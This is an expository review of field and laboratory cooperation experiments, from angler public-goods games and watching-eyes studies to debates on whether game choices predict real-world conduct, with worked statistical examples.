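To find out why the anglers did not cooperate, Stoop and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They wrote a pen-and-paper version in which players chose to "catch" zero, one or two virtual fish per period. Each fish caught paid the player 1 euro, and each fish left paid the other three players 50 cents each. Over six periods, a player earned 12 euros if everyone always caught two fish and 18 if everyone caught none, so average earnings measure how much players limited their catch.

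| Who played the virtual game | Groups | Average earnings | Share of virtual fish left uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a university laboratory | 8 | €12.98 | 16% |
| Anglers in the pond's restaurant, laid out like a laboratory | 8 | €13.65 | 28% |
| Anglers at the water's edge, while they fished | 7 | €14.30 | 38% |

The anglers cooperated more than the students, and more beside the water than in the restaurant. Both differences were statistically significant. So neither the participants nor the location can explain why cooperation disappeared when the fish were real. The wording cannot explain it either, because the virtual game also used the words "fish" and "pond".

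Another possible reason was that the real game mixed fish and money. Cooperating meant giving up fish so that others could have money, and anglers could tell themselves that the others would rather be fishing too. The researchers therefore designed a further game in which catching fewer fish early on allowed more fishing later. Each group of four could catch up to eight fish in the first hour. The quota for the next hour depended on how many of those eight were left uncaught, and it grew most if four were left. A group that used up its quota had to leave. Anglers kept their fish and received 5 euros for each one.

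A perfectly cooperative group would catch four fish in each of the first three hours and eight in the last, 20 in all. A selfish group would try to catch all eight in the first hour and go home. The eight groups that played did not cast less often when the quota ran low or save their effort for the last hour. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015) also conclude in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* that behaviour in a similar game strongly supports the selfish prediction.

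The difficulty of catching trout weakens this evidence too. Six of the eight groups still had part of their quota left when the session ended, so holding back earlier would only have reduced their catch. They did take a risk by continuing to fish when few fish remained, but it is hard to tell selfish anglers from those who correctly expected not to catch many.

### What it is about fishing

Stoop and colleagues conclude that the activity itself makes the decisive difference, because people will give up money, but not fishing, for their group. They answer the objection that anglers come to a pond to fish by pointing out that students come to a laboratory to earn money, yet still give some of it away.

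The conclusion fits the results, but "the activity" covers several differences between the two games. Anglers in the virtual game kept fishing beside the pond as they played, so by cooperating they gave up a little money but no fishing time. They decided once per period, whereas anglers in the real game had to resist casting for 40 minutes. The researchers approached players in the virtual game while they were already fishing, but players in the real game had signed up for a study two weeks earlier and may have been keener. A further test could have anglers commit before each period to a limit of zero, one or two real fish. If they then cooperated, the obstacle in the real game would be the temptation to cast rather than an unwillingness to give up fish.

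Cooperation was at least as good a deal for the group in the real game. Giving up a virtual fish cost the player 1 euro and gave the others 1.50 in total, while giving up a real one, worth about 3.50 to the average angler surveyed, gave them 6.

Other experiments with real tasks have had mixed results. Stoop and colleagues mention students who picked 30 per cent fewer oranges under a shared reward than when a bonus went to the most productive group, and diners who ordered more expensive meals when six people split the bill. But workers at a fruit farm cooperated, as long as they could see how fast the others were picking. The researchers do not claim that commercial fishermen would behave like their hobby anglers, and all their real fishing took place at one pond. Their findings there do not justify conclusions about all cooperation that takes effort.

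### Punishment and reward beside the water

Players in many laboratory games cooperate more if they can punish or reward one another. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop returned to the pond with 112 anglers in 28 groups to test whether this was also true of fishing (*Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment*, 2011).

Each session had two parts. In the first 90 minutes, an angler could catch up to two fish per half hour. In the second part, which lasted up to 150 minutes, there was no limit and each fish earned the angler a 2-euro bonus. But every fish caught in the first part shortened the second part by ten minutes for each of the other three group members. In eight groups, anglers could give up five minutes of their own second part to take 15 minutes from someone else's. In another eight, they could give up five minutes to add 15 to someone else's. The remaining twelve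 groups had neither option.

The three kinds of group caught about the same number of fish and cast about equally often. Anglers who had caught nothing used 26 of 59 opportunities to punish someone who had caught something, but only 3 of 151 to punish someone who had also caught nothing. The punishment didn't work as intended, because people who were punished more tended to catch more fish in the next half hour.

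Noussair and colleagues suggest that anglers admire skilful fishing, so a person with a good catch may consider punishment unfair and fish even harder. They also point to a laboratory study in which players harvested a shared resource in real time and punishment worked only if they could talk. Alsobay and colleagues found that communication was the best predictor of whether punishment helps. The anglers at the pond could not talk, so anyone who lost 15 minutes had to guess why.

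The low catches also make it doubtful that the anglers had anything to gain from cooperating. In the groups with punishment, the average angler caught about a third of a fish per half hour, so someone who sat out a half hour saved the other three a total of only about ten minutes of later fishing. Even with the bonus, that is too little to justify giving up 30 minutes of one's own fishing. Before the experiment, 19 of 21 surveyed customers had said they would rather wait 90 minutes and then fish freely for 150 than fish for 90 minutes and stop. But in the experiment, anglers who did not cooperate lost only about half an hour of their later fishing, not all of it.

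Catching nothing was also a poor sign of cooperation, because it happened in nearly three quarters of cases, mostly to people who were trying to catch fish. An angler could therefore punish a groupmate for a lucky catch. Punishment and reward did not change how hard these people fished, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether such incentives work in a real dilemma.

### Eyes at the bus stop

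Unlike the anglers, who knew the rules of their game, people in a natural field experiment do not know they are taking part in one, so they cannot try to please the researchers or treat their decision as a puzzle. However, the researchers usually have to infer what people believed and what they stood to gain.

*Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* (Francey and Bergmüller, 2012) tested the idea that eyes, even printed ones, make people behave as if someone could judge them. The researchers left two empty bottles and a newspaper on benches at 14 bus stops in Geneva. A sign above the bench asked people to throw litter away, with a picture of either eyes or flowers below it. For two minutes, an observer across the road watched the first person to arrive.

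Images of eyes did not significantly affect whether people cleared any litter. Sixteen of 49 people (33 per cent) cleared some under the eyes, compared with 12 of 44 (27 per cent) under images of flowers. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. Among the 28 who cleared something, those under the eyes spent about twice as long clearing litter as those under the flowers.

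The title is based on that second result, the weaker of the two. If the eyes changed who cleared litter, the 16 and the 12 may be different kinds of people. Some may also have cleared the bench only because they wanted a clean seat, since about 38 per cent of those who sat down cleared litter, compared with 20 per cent of those who stood.

Bateson, Callow and colleagues (2013), in *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social*, ran a larger test at Newcastle University. They attached leaflets to parked bicycles and watched what 620 returning cyclists did with them. Of the 602 who removed the leaflet, 27 per cent dropped it on the ground. Large posters of eyes made no difference to littering overall. It was lower near the posters only when at least six other people were around, whereas earlier studies had tended to find the effect when few people were present. Three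 of the six bicycle racks already had the posters and the other three had none, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the eyes from other differences between the racks.

Most later tests have not found that images of eyes increase prosocial behaviour. Manesi and Pollet dropped 540 letters in 13 neighbourhoods and found no evidence that images of eyes made people more likely to return them (*No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*). Lennon, Grant and Montrose found no increase in giving to charity (*Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations*, 2017). Rotella, Sparks and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect (*No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 2021).

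Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree partly because they cover different behaviour. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, two by Stefanie Northover and colleagues, one covering 26 experiments with 2,700 people, found that watching eyes had no overall effect on generosity. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* covers 15 experiments with 2,035 people and reports that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. *Does observability affect prosociality?* also covers other ways of making people feel observed, and reports a small positive effect.

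In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) defends the early field experiments. In the best known, members of a research group at Newcastle paid more into an honesty box for their drinks when a picture of eyes hung above it. Nettle reports that the team published all its experiments, which would rule out selective publication as an explanation for its successes. A failed laboratory test with small sums also does not directly contradict a result from a coffee room. But field tests have failed too, and a researcher who puts up a picture of eyes today should expect a small effect or none.

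### Students who learned how many others gave

Conditional cooperation is easier to study than the effect of watching eyes if researchers can truthfully tell people what others do. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, did this at the University of Zurich. Every semester, students there decided anonymously whether to add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a fund that lent money to students in financial difficulty, and whether to add 5 francs for a fund that supported foreign students.

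The university told 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64 per cent of students had given to both funds, and another 1,000 that 46 per cent had. Both figures were correct; the higher came from a recent semester and the lower was a ten-year average. Of the students who then re-enrolled, 77.0 per cent in the first group gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7 per cent in the second and 72.9 per cent of those who had received no figure.

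The 2.3-point difference between the first two groups was not significant (p = 0.23). However, most students had a firm habit, since more than half had given every time and about a tenth never had. After adjusting for past giving, Frey and Meier estimate the difference at 4.6 points (p ≈ 0.03), so giving rose by about a quarter of the 18-point increase in the reported share of givers. Students who had given only some of the time reacted most. This is decent evidence for conditional cooperation with real money, though it depends on the adjustment.

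Frey and Meier did not know what share of givers the 2,000 students expected. A student who had expected 80 per cent to give would have found even the higher figure discouraging. Asking the students beforehand could have revealed the experiment or changed their decisions, so the researchers asked a separate group of 500 to guess the share of givers, with a reward for accuracy. Those who answered guessed 57 per cent on average, and the true figure was 67 per cent.

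In the separate group, students who expected 64 per cent to give were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to give than those who expected 46 per cent. This difference is more than twice the effect of telling people these figures, so a survey alone would have exaggerated how much people respond to one another. Much of the correlation between beliefs and behaviour probably arises because generous people assume that others are generous too.

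Frey and Meier acknowledge that they can't tell why the information worked. Students may have wanted to fit in or do their fair share, or they may have taken other people's donations as a sign that the funds were well run. This also wasn't quite a public-goods game, because most of those who paid would never use either fund.

### Names on a sign-up sheet

In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) studied a shared good, a reliable electricity supply. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric wanted households to let it turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand was very high. Participating households put up with some discomfort on hot days, while everyone on the grid benefited from a lower risk of blackouts.

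The researchers sent invitations to residents of 15 housing associations and posted sign-up sheets near their mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, which neighbours could read, while others asked only for a code that did not reveal who had signed. Among the 1,408 residents whose invitation described the benefit to others, 8.8 per cent signed the sheets with names and 3.0 per cent signed those with codes.

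| Residents | Code only | Name visible |
|---|---|---|
| All who read about the public benefit | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Those in apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Those in houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A further 1,005 who did not read about the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

An offer of 25 dollars raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues calculate that the utility would have had to offer 174 dollars to match the effect of visible names. The calculation assumes that seven times the money would have seven times the effect. It also scales up an estimate close to zero, so the true figure could be very different.

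The researchers attribute the effect to reputation. People in apartment buildings meet their neighbours more often, and owners expect to live near them for longer, so both have more reason to care what the neighbours think. These comparisons fit the explanation, but people were not randomly assigned to their housing, and owners differ from renters in many other ways.

The last row of the table makes the threefold increase look less general. When names were visible, about the same share of people signed whether or not the invitation mentioned the public benefit, but when codes were used, the share was half as large if the invitation mentioned it. The threefold increase is therefore partly due to how few people signed anonymously after reading about the public benefit, and it is not obvious why that appeal would have put them off. The difference between the two kinds of invitation was also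 uncertain (p = 0.098).

Yoeli and colleagues also describe their result as evidence of indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others later receive help from third parties. *Helping in humans and other animals* distinguishes this from mere concern for one's reputation. The sign-up sheets can reveal concern for reputation, but nobody checked whether neighbours later treated the people who had signed any better. Some residents may have just copied a neighbour whose name they recognised. The researchers also could not see how much each household minded a warmer flat. For someone who is at work all day, joining may have been no sacrifice.

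A much larger experiment did not display names. Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli (2016), in *Potential follow-up increases private contributions to public goods*, studied letters that encouraged people to vote, in an experiment with 770,946 people. Some letters added that someone might call after the election to ask about the experience of voting. That addition raised turnout by more than a typical letter of this kind does. The result suggests that people respond to the prospect of having to account for themselves, even to a stranger.

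### Consent from people who do not know

The anglers could decline to take part, and once at the pond they knew what the researchers were measuring. Researchers can't offer bus passengers the same choice without giving away the experiment. United States rules let an ethics board waive consent only if, among other things, the risk is minimal. Whether the risk is minimal depends on what the researchers do and record.

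In Geneva, Francey and Bergmüller did not seek a formal ethics permit because they considered a picture and some litter harmless. They recorded no names and filmed nobody. After watching each person, they asked some questions, explained the experiment and requested consent to use the answers. This lets people decide whether their answers are used, but some left on their bus before the conversation was finished. Asking for consent afterwards can also bias results if people who ignored the litter are embarrassed and refuse more often than those who cleared it. At Newcastle, the ethics committee waived consent, and the researchers neither approached nor identified the cyclists.

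Frey and Meier's students were spending their own money, so it mattered that the information they were given was true. An invented figure of 90 per cent would have made the test stronger but persuaded some students to donate on false grounds. To avoid this, the researchers used two correct figures from different periods and accepted a smaller contrast.

The Californian experiment raises a harder question because its effect depended on social pressure. Residents who refused to join the programme could not stop their neighbours from noticing that their names were missing. Yoeli and colleagues acknowledge that privacy has to be weighed against the benefits of such pressure. The harm was probably slight, and people are used to sign-up sheets with names on them. A similar sheet for debt counselling or a medical study would reveal much more, and an ethics board should not treat the two as equivalent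 just because they use the same method.

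## Whether choices in a game predict conduct elsewhere

The anglers at the Dutch pond gave up virtual fish for their group but went on catching real ones. Researchers who run a game at a fair or in a village usually want to learn about something outside it, such as who would help to repair a well. They may be making any of three claims:

- The level carries over. If players give 60 per cent of their tokens, people elsewhere do about 60 per cent of what they could for their group.
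- The direction of an effect carries over. If players give more when they can see what others give, so do people elsewhere, though the increase may be larger or smaller.
- Differences between people carry over. Those who give the most in the game also do the most for their group elsewhere.

Suppose 60 of 100 residents give their token in a game at a street party, and 30 of the 100 later help clean the local park. The rate of helping in the park is half the rate of giving in the game. If 18 of those 30 had given their token, then 30 per cent of the givers and 30 per cent of the others came, so giving in the game did not predict who would help. If 28 of them had, then about 47 per cent of the givers and 5 per cent of the others came, so giving was a good predictor of who would help, even though fewer people helped than gave. In either case, if publishing names raises both giving in the game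 and attendance in the park, the game correctly predicts the direction of that effect.

A festival team that announces how cooperative the public is assumes that people cooperate as much elsewhere as they do in the game. If the team is comparing two versions of a game, only the direction of the difference needs to hold elsewhere. Sorting players into types, as in Dr. Brain, assumes that the differences between players last beyond the game.

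### Why people may be more generous in a game

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, gave reasons to doubt that the level carries over. In their model, a person weighs the money that an action brings against how right or wrong it feels:

satisfaction from action a = W(a, v) + M(a, v, n, s)

W is the value of the money, and M is the moral satisfaction. Both depend on the stakes (v). M also depends on the norms people apply to the situation (n) and on scrutiny (s), which is how closely others watch them.

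The argument against generalizing from how much people contribute in the laboratory has four premises. Researchers record every choice, and people behave better when someone is watching. Researchers set the payoffs and write the instructions, but they do not control the norms and experiences players bring from outside. The sums are small, so doing the right thing costs little. Finally, people decide whether to take part, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

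A player might have 20 tokens worth 10 cents each and get back 0.4 of every token given. Giving all 20 then costs 1.20 euros. If the moral satisfaction of giving them is worth 3 euros when an experimenter is watching but 1 euro in private, the player will give everything when watched and not when alone. If each token is worth 1 euro, giving everything costs 12 euros, and the player keeps the tokens even when watched, unless the moral satisfaction has also grown fourfold. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt and List expect experiments with low stakes to overstate altruism for this reason.

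Onlookers and small prizes should make people at a fair look more generous than they would be when paying a real bill in private. But a games festival may also remind them that players are supposed to try to win, which would make them give less. Nobody knows which influence is larger at a given event.

List's experiments with sports-card dealers are among the best-known evidence on this question. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes how buyers offered a price and dealers then chose the quality of the card to hand over. Higher offers brought better cards when dealers knew they were in an experiment, but price and quality had little statistical relationship when dealers were at their ordinary market and did not know. Local dealers, who had more reason to protect their reputations, responded more to the price in some conditions,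 which suggests that reputation mattered more than kindness.

The economist Colin Camerer reanalysed these data and objected that some of the differences were only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List replied that Camerer used unusual tests and concentrated on a small part of the data. Camerer accepted that dealers supplied better quality when they knew about the experiment. This result supports the premise about scrutiny, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a public-goods game, because a dealer and a buyer trade privately and nobody free-rides on a group.

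The evidence on who takes part is mixed. Al-Ubaydli and List found little sign of selection in their own framed field experiments. They also describe a study by Slonim and colleagues, who collected data on 892 economics students in class and then invited them to a laboratory experiment. Those who came spent less per week, worked fewer hours and volunteered more often than the others, although they did not volunteer for more hours in total.

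### Objections from Falk, Heckman and Camerer

The economists Armin Falk and James Heckman objected that field experiments face the same difficulty. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain their argument, which starts from an outcome Y with many causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

An experiment changes one cause, X₁, and holds the other causes at their local values. The effect will be the same size elsewhere only if it does not depend on the other causes and each additional unit of X₁ adds the same amount to the outcome.

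Let Y be the number of tokens a player gives. X₁ is 1 if players see one another's contributions and 0 if they do not, and X₂ is 1 among friends and 0 among strangers. In the following case, seeing contributions adds 2 tokens in any company:

Y = 6 + 2X₁ + 3X₂

But the two causes may reinforce each other:

Y = 6 + 2X₁ + 3X₂ + 4X₁X₂

If seeing contributions adds 2 tokens among strangers and 6 among friends, an estimate from strangers at a fair would be wrong for friends in a village, and vice versa, even though both games were played outside the laboratory.

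Camerer made two further objections. The first is that researchers can change most features of a laboratory experiment to match a particular setting, except the observation of participants, which ethics rules usually require. The second is that experiments meant to guide a policy must apply to the place in question, but whether results apply to a particular place is irrelevant for experiments that test general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund reject the second objection because a principle that holds only in the laboratory is not general.

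Al-Ubaydli and List answer Falk and Heckman by considering how widely a result applies. If it applies to very different situations, neither laboratory nor field experiments have an advantage. If it applies only to similar situations, field experiments are more useful, because a situation similar to a real market is usually another real market, while one similar to a laboratory game is another artificial game. If it applies nowhere else, a field experiment still provides information about one real situation. The strict condition that the effects of different causes simply add up is necessary only for applying a result to very different situations. For similar ones, it is enough that small changes in the circumstances cause small changes in the effect.

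This is a good reason to prefer the pond to the laboratory for learning about other ponds. It doesn't establish how similar two situations must be for results from one to apply to the other, and a commercial trawler may differ from a hobby angler's pond as much as a computer room does. By the same reasoning, a token game at one fair is mainly evidence about token games at other fairs. Al-Ubaydli and List also grant that some questions can't be studied in natural field experiments and that laboratory experiments are easier to repeat.

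### When the direction is enough

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that much of this dispute was misdirected, because most experimenters want to know whether something raises or lowers cooperation, not by how much. The direction carries over if increasing the cause always moves the outcome the same way and no other difference between the settings reverses the effect. In both equations above, seeing contributions increases giving, though by different amounts. If the last term were −4X₁X₂ instead, seeing contributions would increase giving by 2 tokens among strangers and reduce it by 2 among friends.

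Levitt and List also think the direction of an effect found in the laboratory is likely to hold elsewhere, so the two camps largely agree on this. Kessler and Vesterlund add that they know of no evidence that differences between the laboratory and other settings, such as scrutiny or the use of students, have reversed an effect.

In an all-pay charity auction, everyone pays what they bid, including the losers. Such auctions raised more money than other methods in theory and in the laboratory, but contributions fell when researchers tried them in the field. Researchers had designed the laboratory experiments on the assumption that everyone would take part, but real donors could stay out, and many did. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute this to an incomplete model rather than to the laboratory itself. They are probably right, but a charity that relied on the laboratory result would still have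 lost money.

Choices in a game at a public event may not predict conduct elsewhere. A visitor who has sat down at a tablet and dislikes the rules will probably finish the game anyway, but a resident who dislikes the rules of a clean-up scheme can stay at home. The direction of an effect can change even between token games. In the large online experiments on punishment, the option to punish raised some groups' earnings and lowered others', depending largely on whether players could talk. A festival team that wants to claim an effect generally runs in one direction should therefore test it under at least two sets of rules that seem likely to produce different results.

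Laboratory games can also help explain the direction of an effect first seen in the field. The students in Zurich, for example, may have taken other people's donations as a sign that the funds were well run. Kessler and Vesterlund describe experiments by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund that varied whether players knew the quality of a public good. Letting one person give before another raised contributions only when the quality was uncertain. This supports the idea that people treat earlier gifts as information, at least when they know little about the cause.

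### Forest users and fishermen

To test whether people's choices in a game predict their conduct elsewhere, researchers must observe the same people, or the same groups, in both settings. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld did this with 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used a game to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group and compared it with the state of the group's forest. Groups with a larger share had more young trees and spent more time on patrols to protect them.

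Patrols may be one way that a willingness to cooperate leads to more trees. But the researchers did not assign people to groups, and members of a group that has looked after its forest well have good reason to expect cooperation from one another. A group's success with its forest may therefore have made its members more cooperative in the game, as well as resulting from their willingness to cooperate.

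In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) compared each Brazilian fisherman's choices in experiments with the equipment he used. Nets and traps with small holes also catch young animals, which leaves less for everyone later. Fishermen who contributed more in a public-goods game used equipment with larger holes. So did those who were more patient in a separate experiment, which makes sense because young shrimp that escape grow and breed. Equipment is a better measure than a survey answer because a fisherman can't easily change it to impress a visiting researcher.

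Studies of other people and activities have had less consistent results. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020) review several in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*. Benz and Meier found a significant link between students' giving in the laboratory and their giving in a university fund-raiser. Voors and colleagues found no link between subsistence farmers' choices in a public-goods game and their contributions to a real community project. Torres-Guevara and Schlüter also found no link among small-scale fishermen in Colombia, although their question was similar to Fehr and Leibbrandt's.

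### The same students in a library and a laboratory

Fast workers and generous players might be the same people for reasons unrelated to free-riding, such as a wish to do well at any task. A study in Munich was designed to rule this out. In October 2008, Englmaier and Gebhardt (2010), in *Free Riding in the Lab and in the Field*, hired 103 students to enter library books into a computer for 55 euros. The students worked in shifts of four, in separate offices, and did not know that this was an experiment. Each shift worked under one of three rules:

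- Shared target: everyone could leave once the four had entered 680 books between them.
- Individual target: each student could leave after entering 170 books.
- Fixed hours: everyone stayed for three and a half hours, however many books they entered.

Students could free-ride only under the shared target. At the average speed of 0.9 books a minute, four students would reach 680 books in about 189 minutes. If one worked at half speed, all four would stay 27 minutes longer. Under the individual target, the slow student would still be working at the job's five-hour limit, after the others had left on time.

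About two weeks later, roughly half of the students came to a laboratory and played the standard game in groups of four, with a return of 0.4 per token. Englmaier and Gebhardt compared their contributions with their working speed, adjusted for a typing test. The correlation was 0.57 for the 20 students with a shared target and 0.02 for the other 30, where 0 means the two measures are unrelated and 1 means students come in exactly the same order on both.

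Englmaier and Gebhardt conclude that the game captures an important part of similar situations in real life. They estimate that, under a shared target, choosing a worker who contributed one standard deviation more in the laboratory would raise speed by 14 per cent, about as much as choosing one whose typing score was one standard deviation higher.

The figure of 0.02, however, combines two groups with very different correlations. The correlation was 0.44 (p = 0.09) among the 16 students with individual targets and −0.12 among the 14 with fixed hours. The students with individual targets could not free-ride, yet their correlation was close to the 0.57 found among students who could. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Cooperative players may work harder whenever finishing early is the reward, whether or not they can free-ride.

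The study also shows why the average level of cooperation and the differences between individuals need separate tests. Students worked at almost the same average speed under all three rules, 0.88 to 0.91 books a minute, so the chance to free-ride did little visible harm. In the laboratory, contributions declined as usual. Anyone who had used the game to predict how much work the library would lose under the shared target would have overestimated the loss.

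### How strong is the average link?

In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) compared participants' choices in several games with participants' reports of their past behaviour and their responses to requests for help or donations after the session. The researchers randomly assigned five such requests. Choices in the public-goods game were related to choices in other games, but the researchers found no significant links with behaviour in the field.

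They also reviewed earlier research and found that 39.7 per cent of the reported correlations were significant, with an average correlation of 0.14. If games had no connection with other behaviour, only about 5 per cent should be significant by chance. So there is probably some connection, unless researchers left a great many failed tests unpublished.

A correlation of 0.14 is very weak, though. It means that one measure accounts for about 2 per cent (0.14 squared) of the variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, 54 per cent of the people who give more than the median in the game would also be above the median on the other measure, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A festival team that labels a visitor "trustful" based on a game has therefore learned little about how that person treats their neighbours.

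Weak links are also easy to miss or exaggerate. A study needs about 400 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. With 20 people, the chance is below 10 per cent, and a result can be significant only if the correlation in the sample is at least 0.44, three times too high. Al-Ubaydli and List give a formula for the probability that a significant finding is true:

probability = power × π / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

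Here π is the share of tested links that exist, α is the significance level, usually 0.05, and power is the chance of detecting a link that exists. If half of all tested links exist, a significant result from a study with 80 per cent power is true 94 per cent of the time. With 9 per cent power, the figure is 64 per cent. The Munich task resembled the game unusually closely, so the true link may be much stronger than average, but a repeat with a few hundred students would be far more convincing than the original with 20.

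### What a noisy measure does to a correlation

A correlation can be low because people behave differently in the two situations, or because researchers have measured their behaviour badly. Someone who would normally give 15 tokens may press the wrong button, or feel mean after queuing in the rain. Such accidents push some generous people down the order and some selfish people up, and they have nothing to do with how the same people behave elsewhere. The observed correlation is therefore lower than the true one:

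observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the other measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Suppose the true correlation between choices in the game and behaviour elsewhere is 0.5, and a single observation of each has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Averaging five equally reliable choices in the game raises the reliability of the game score to 0.77 and the observed correlation to 0.28. Averaging five observations of the other behaviour as well raises the observed correlation to 0.38.

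Most festival games record only one or a few choices, so their correlations with conduct elsewhere are likely to be low even if character matters a good deal. Recording several choices helps, but rounds of a repeated game are not ideal, because what a person gives in round six also depends on their groupmates. Separate decisions without feedback avoid this problem. Measuring whole groups, as in the Ethiopian forests, also reduces noise, because chance variation in individual choices partly cancels out.

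Noise alone is unlikely to explain an average correlation as low as 0.14. If the true correlation were 0.5, both measures would need a reliability of only about 0.28 to produce that average, which means nearly three quarters of the differences between people on each measure would be noise. Choices within a session are usually much more consistent than that. In Honduras, for instance, most villagers who started as high or low contributors remained so ten rounds later. But consistency over half an hour is weaker evidence of a lasting trait than consistency over several months.

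### Making the game more like the climate

Perhaps games predict poorly because they differ too much from the situations researchers have in mind. Goeschl and colleagues tested this in Heidelberg with 43 students and 92 other residents. Each person first received 10 euros and decided how much to spend on retiring European emission permits, which reduces the amount of carbon dioxide that companies may emit. They then made ten separate public-goods decisions without learning any results.

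The ten decisions differed in group size, return per token, and whether the giver received the same return as the others. Protecting the climate involves a huge group and a tiny personal return, so the versions with 12 or 15 players and low returns resembled it most.

| Version of the game | Average return per token | Correlation with the climate choice, everyone | Students | Other residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
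| 3 players, equal returns (the standard game) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 players, equal returns | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| 12 or 15 players, equal returns | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 15 players, giver receives more than the others | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 12 or 15 players, others receive more than the giver | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The average participant gave 34 per cent of their tokens in the games and 27 per cent of their money to the climate. These averages were similar, but mostly different people were generous in each task. The correlation between average giving in the games and giving to the climate was 0.13. Goeschl and colleagues correctly describe this as not significant, but it is almost exactly the average correlation in Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's review. With 135 participants, they had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting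 a correlation of that size.

Noise in the game decisions was not the main reason they predicted the climate choice poorly. Correlations between pairs of the ten decisions ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, and their average had a reliability of about 0.94. Even if the single climate choice had a reliability of only 0.5, its correlation with that average would be about 0.19 after correction for measurement error.

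Goeschl and colleagues see promise in making games resemble the real situation more closely, especially for students. However, the version with large groups, equal returns and the lowest return per token predicted conduct no better than the standard game. The higher figures for students rest on only 42 people, after the researchers excluded one outlier. Complete free-riding carried over somewhat better than the amount given. Of the 17 people who gave nothing in any of the games, ten (59 per cent) also gave nothing towards protecting the climate, compared with 39 per cent of all participants.

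Everyone made the climate choice in the same laboratory session, so the study did not observe daily life, where influences such as train fares could weaken the link further. Its results are a reason for caution about the Barcelona climate game, which Goeschl and colleagues list among the experiments researchers have used to argue for particular climate policies. How much players contributed in that game may not predict whether they fly on holiday or cycle to work.

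### Where the link seems strongest

The most recent meta-analysis of environmental behaviour suggests that where researchers measure preferences may matter. In *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?*, Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues (2026) pooled 299 results from 39 papers that compared how people deal with risk, delay and the interests of others with their environmental behaviour outside the experiment. For the three kinds of preference combined, the link was significant only when researchers had measured them in the field.

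Nichols and colleagues found that concern for others, considered separately, predicted environmental behaviour, and that the link was stronger when the task referred to real consequences or took place in the field. The Brazilian and Ethiopian results fit this pattern, but the location may not be the reason. Researchers who run games in villages often choose people who depend on a shared forest or fishery for their living and are familiar with the idea of a common pot. A game at a music festival also takes place outside the laboratory, but its players may have little in common. Organisers who want a game to predict behaviour would do better to choose players who share a real resource, and to describe that resource in the game, than simply to hold the game outdoors.

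Researchers have to decide what the game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can explain almost any result afterwards. If a game fails to predict whether people donate blood, they can say that the game was never about donating blood, and if it succeeds, they can easily think of a similarity between the two. Past studies have connected such games with activities as different as drinking beer and voting for parents' representatives at school.

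Navarro-Martinez and Pirla examined which real situations economists connect with the games. They read 52 papers from leading journals, used a language model to search 433 more, and surveyed 89 people on the mailing list of an association of experimental economists. Among the papers in the larger search that used public-goods games and mentioned any real situation, 65 per cent mentioned political and social issues, 43 per cent groups and teams, 34 per cent the design of pay and penalties, and 20 per cent environmental policy. In their combined ranking across all the games they studied, social and household life came first and charity second.

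In the leading journals, the language model found references to real situations in 87 per cent of the papers it selected, compared with 65 per cent in the researchers' own reading. The order of the ranking therefore matters more than the exact percentages. More importantly, the ranking shows what economists expect, and they could all be wrong. It can still help researchers choose a situation to study before they collect data. By that standard, the Munich library was a sensible place to look, because groups and teams rank high for public-goods games.

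### Adding a second choice at a public event

A festival team could test whether choices in the game predict later cooperation by giving players a chance to cooperate afterward. For example, a steward at the exit who does not know what anyone chose could ask each player to spend ten minutes clearing litter from the festival field. The team would have to name this task in its plan beforehand and use several separate decisions in the game to reduce noise. It could use anonymous codes to match each player's game choices with their response to the steward.

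It is hard to decide how soon after the game to observe other behavior. Someone who has just given 20 tokens may help with the litter to be consistent, or may feel that they have done enough for one day. Goeschl and colleagues note that the evidence for both reactions is mixed. Waiting a few weeks makes either less likely, but some people will not come back, and those who do may be more cooperative. In Munich, only about half of the students returned after two weeks. If a festival lost the same share and needed both measurements from 400 people, it would need about 800 players at the start, more than the 541 who played Dr. Brain.
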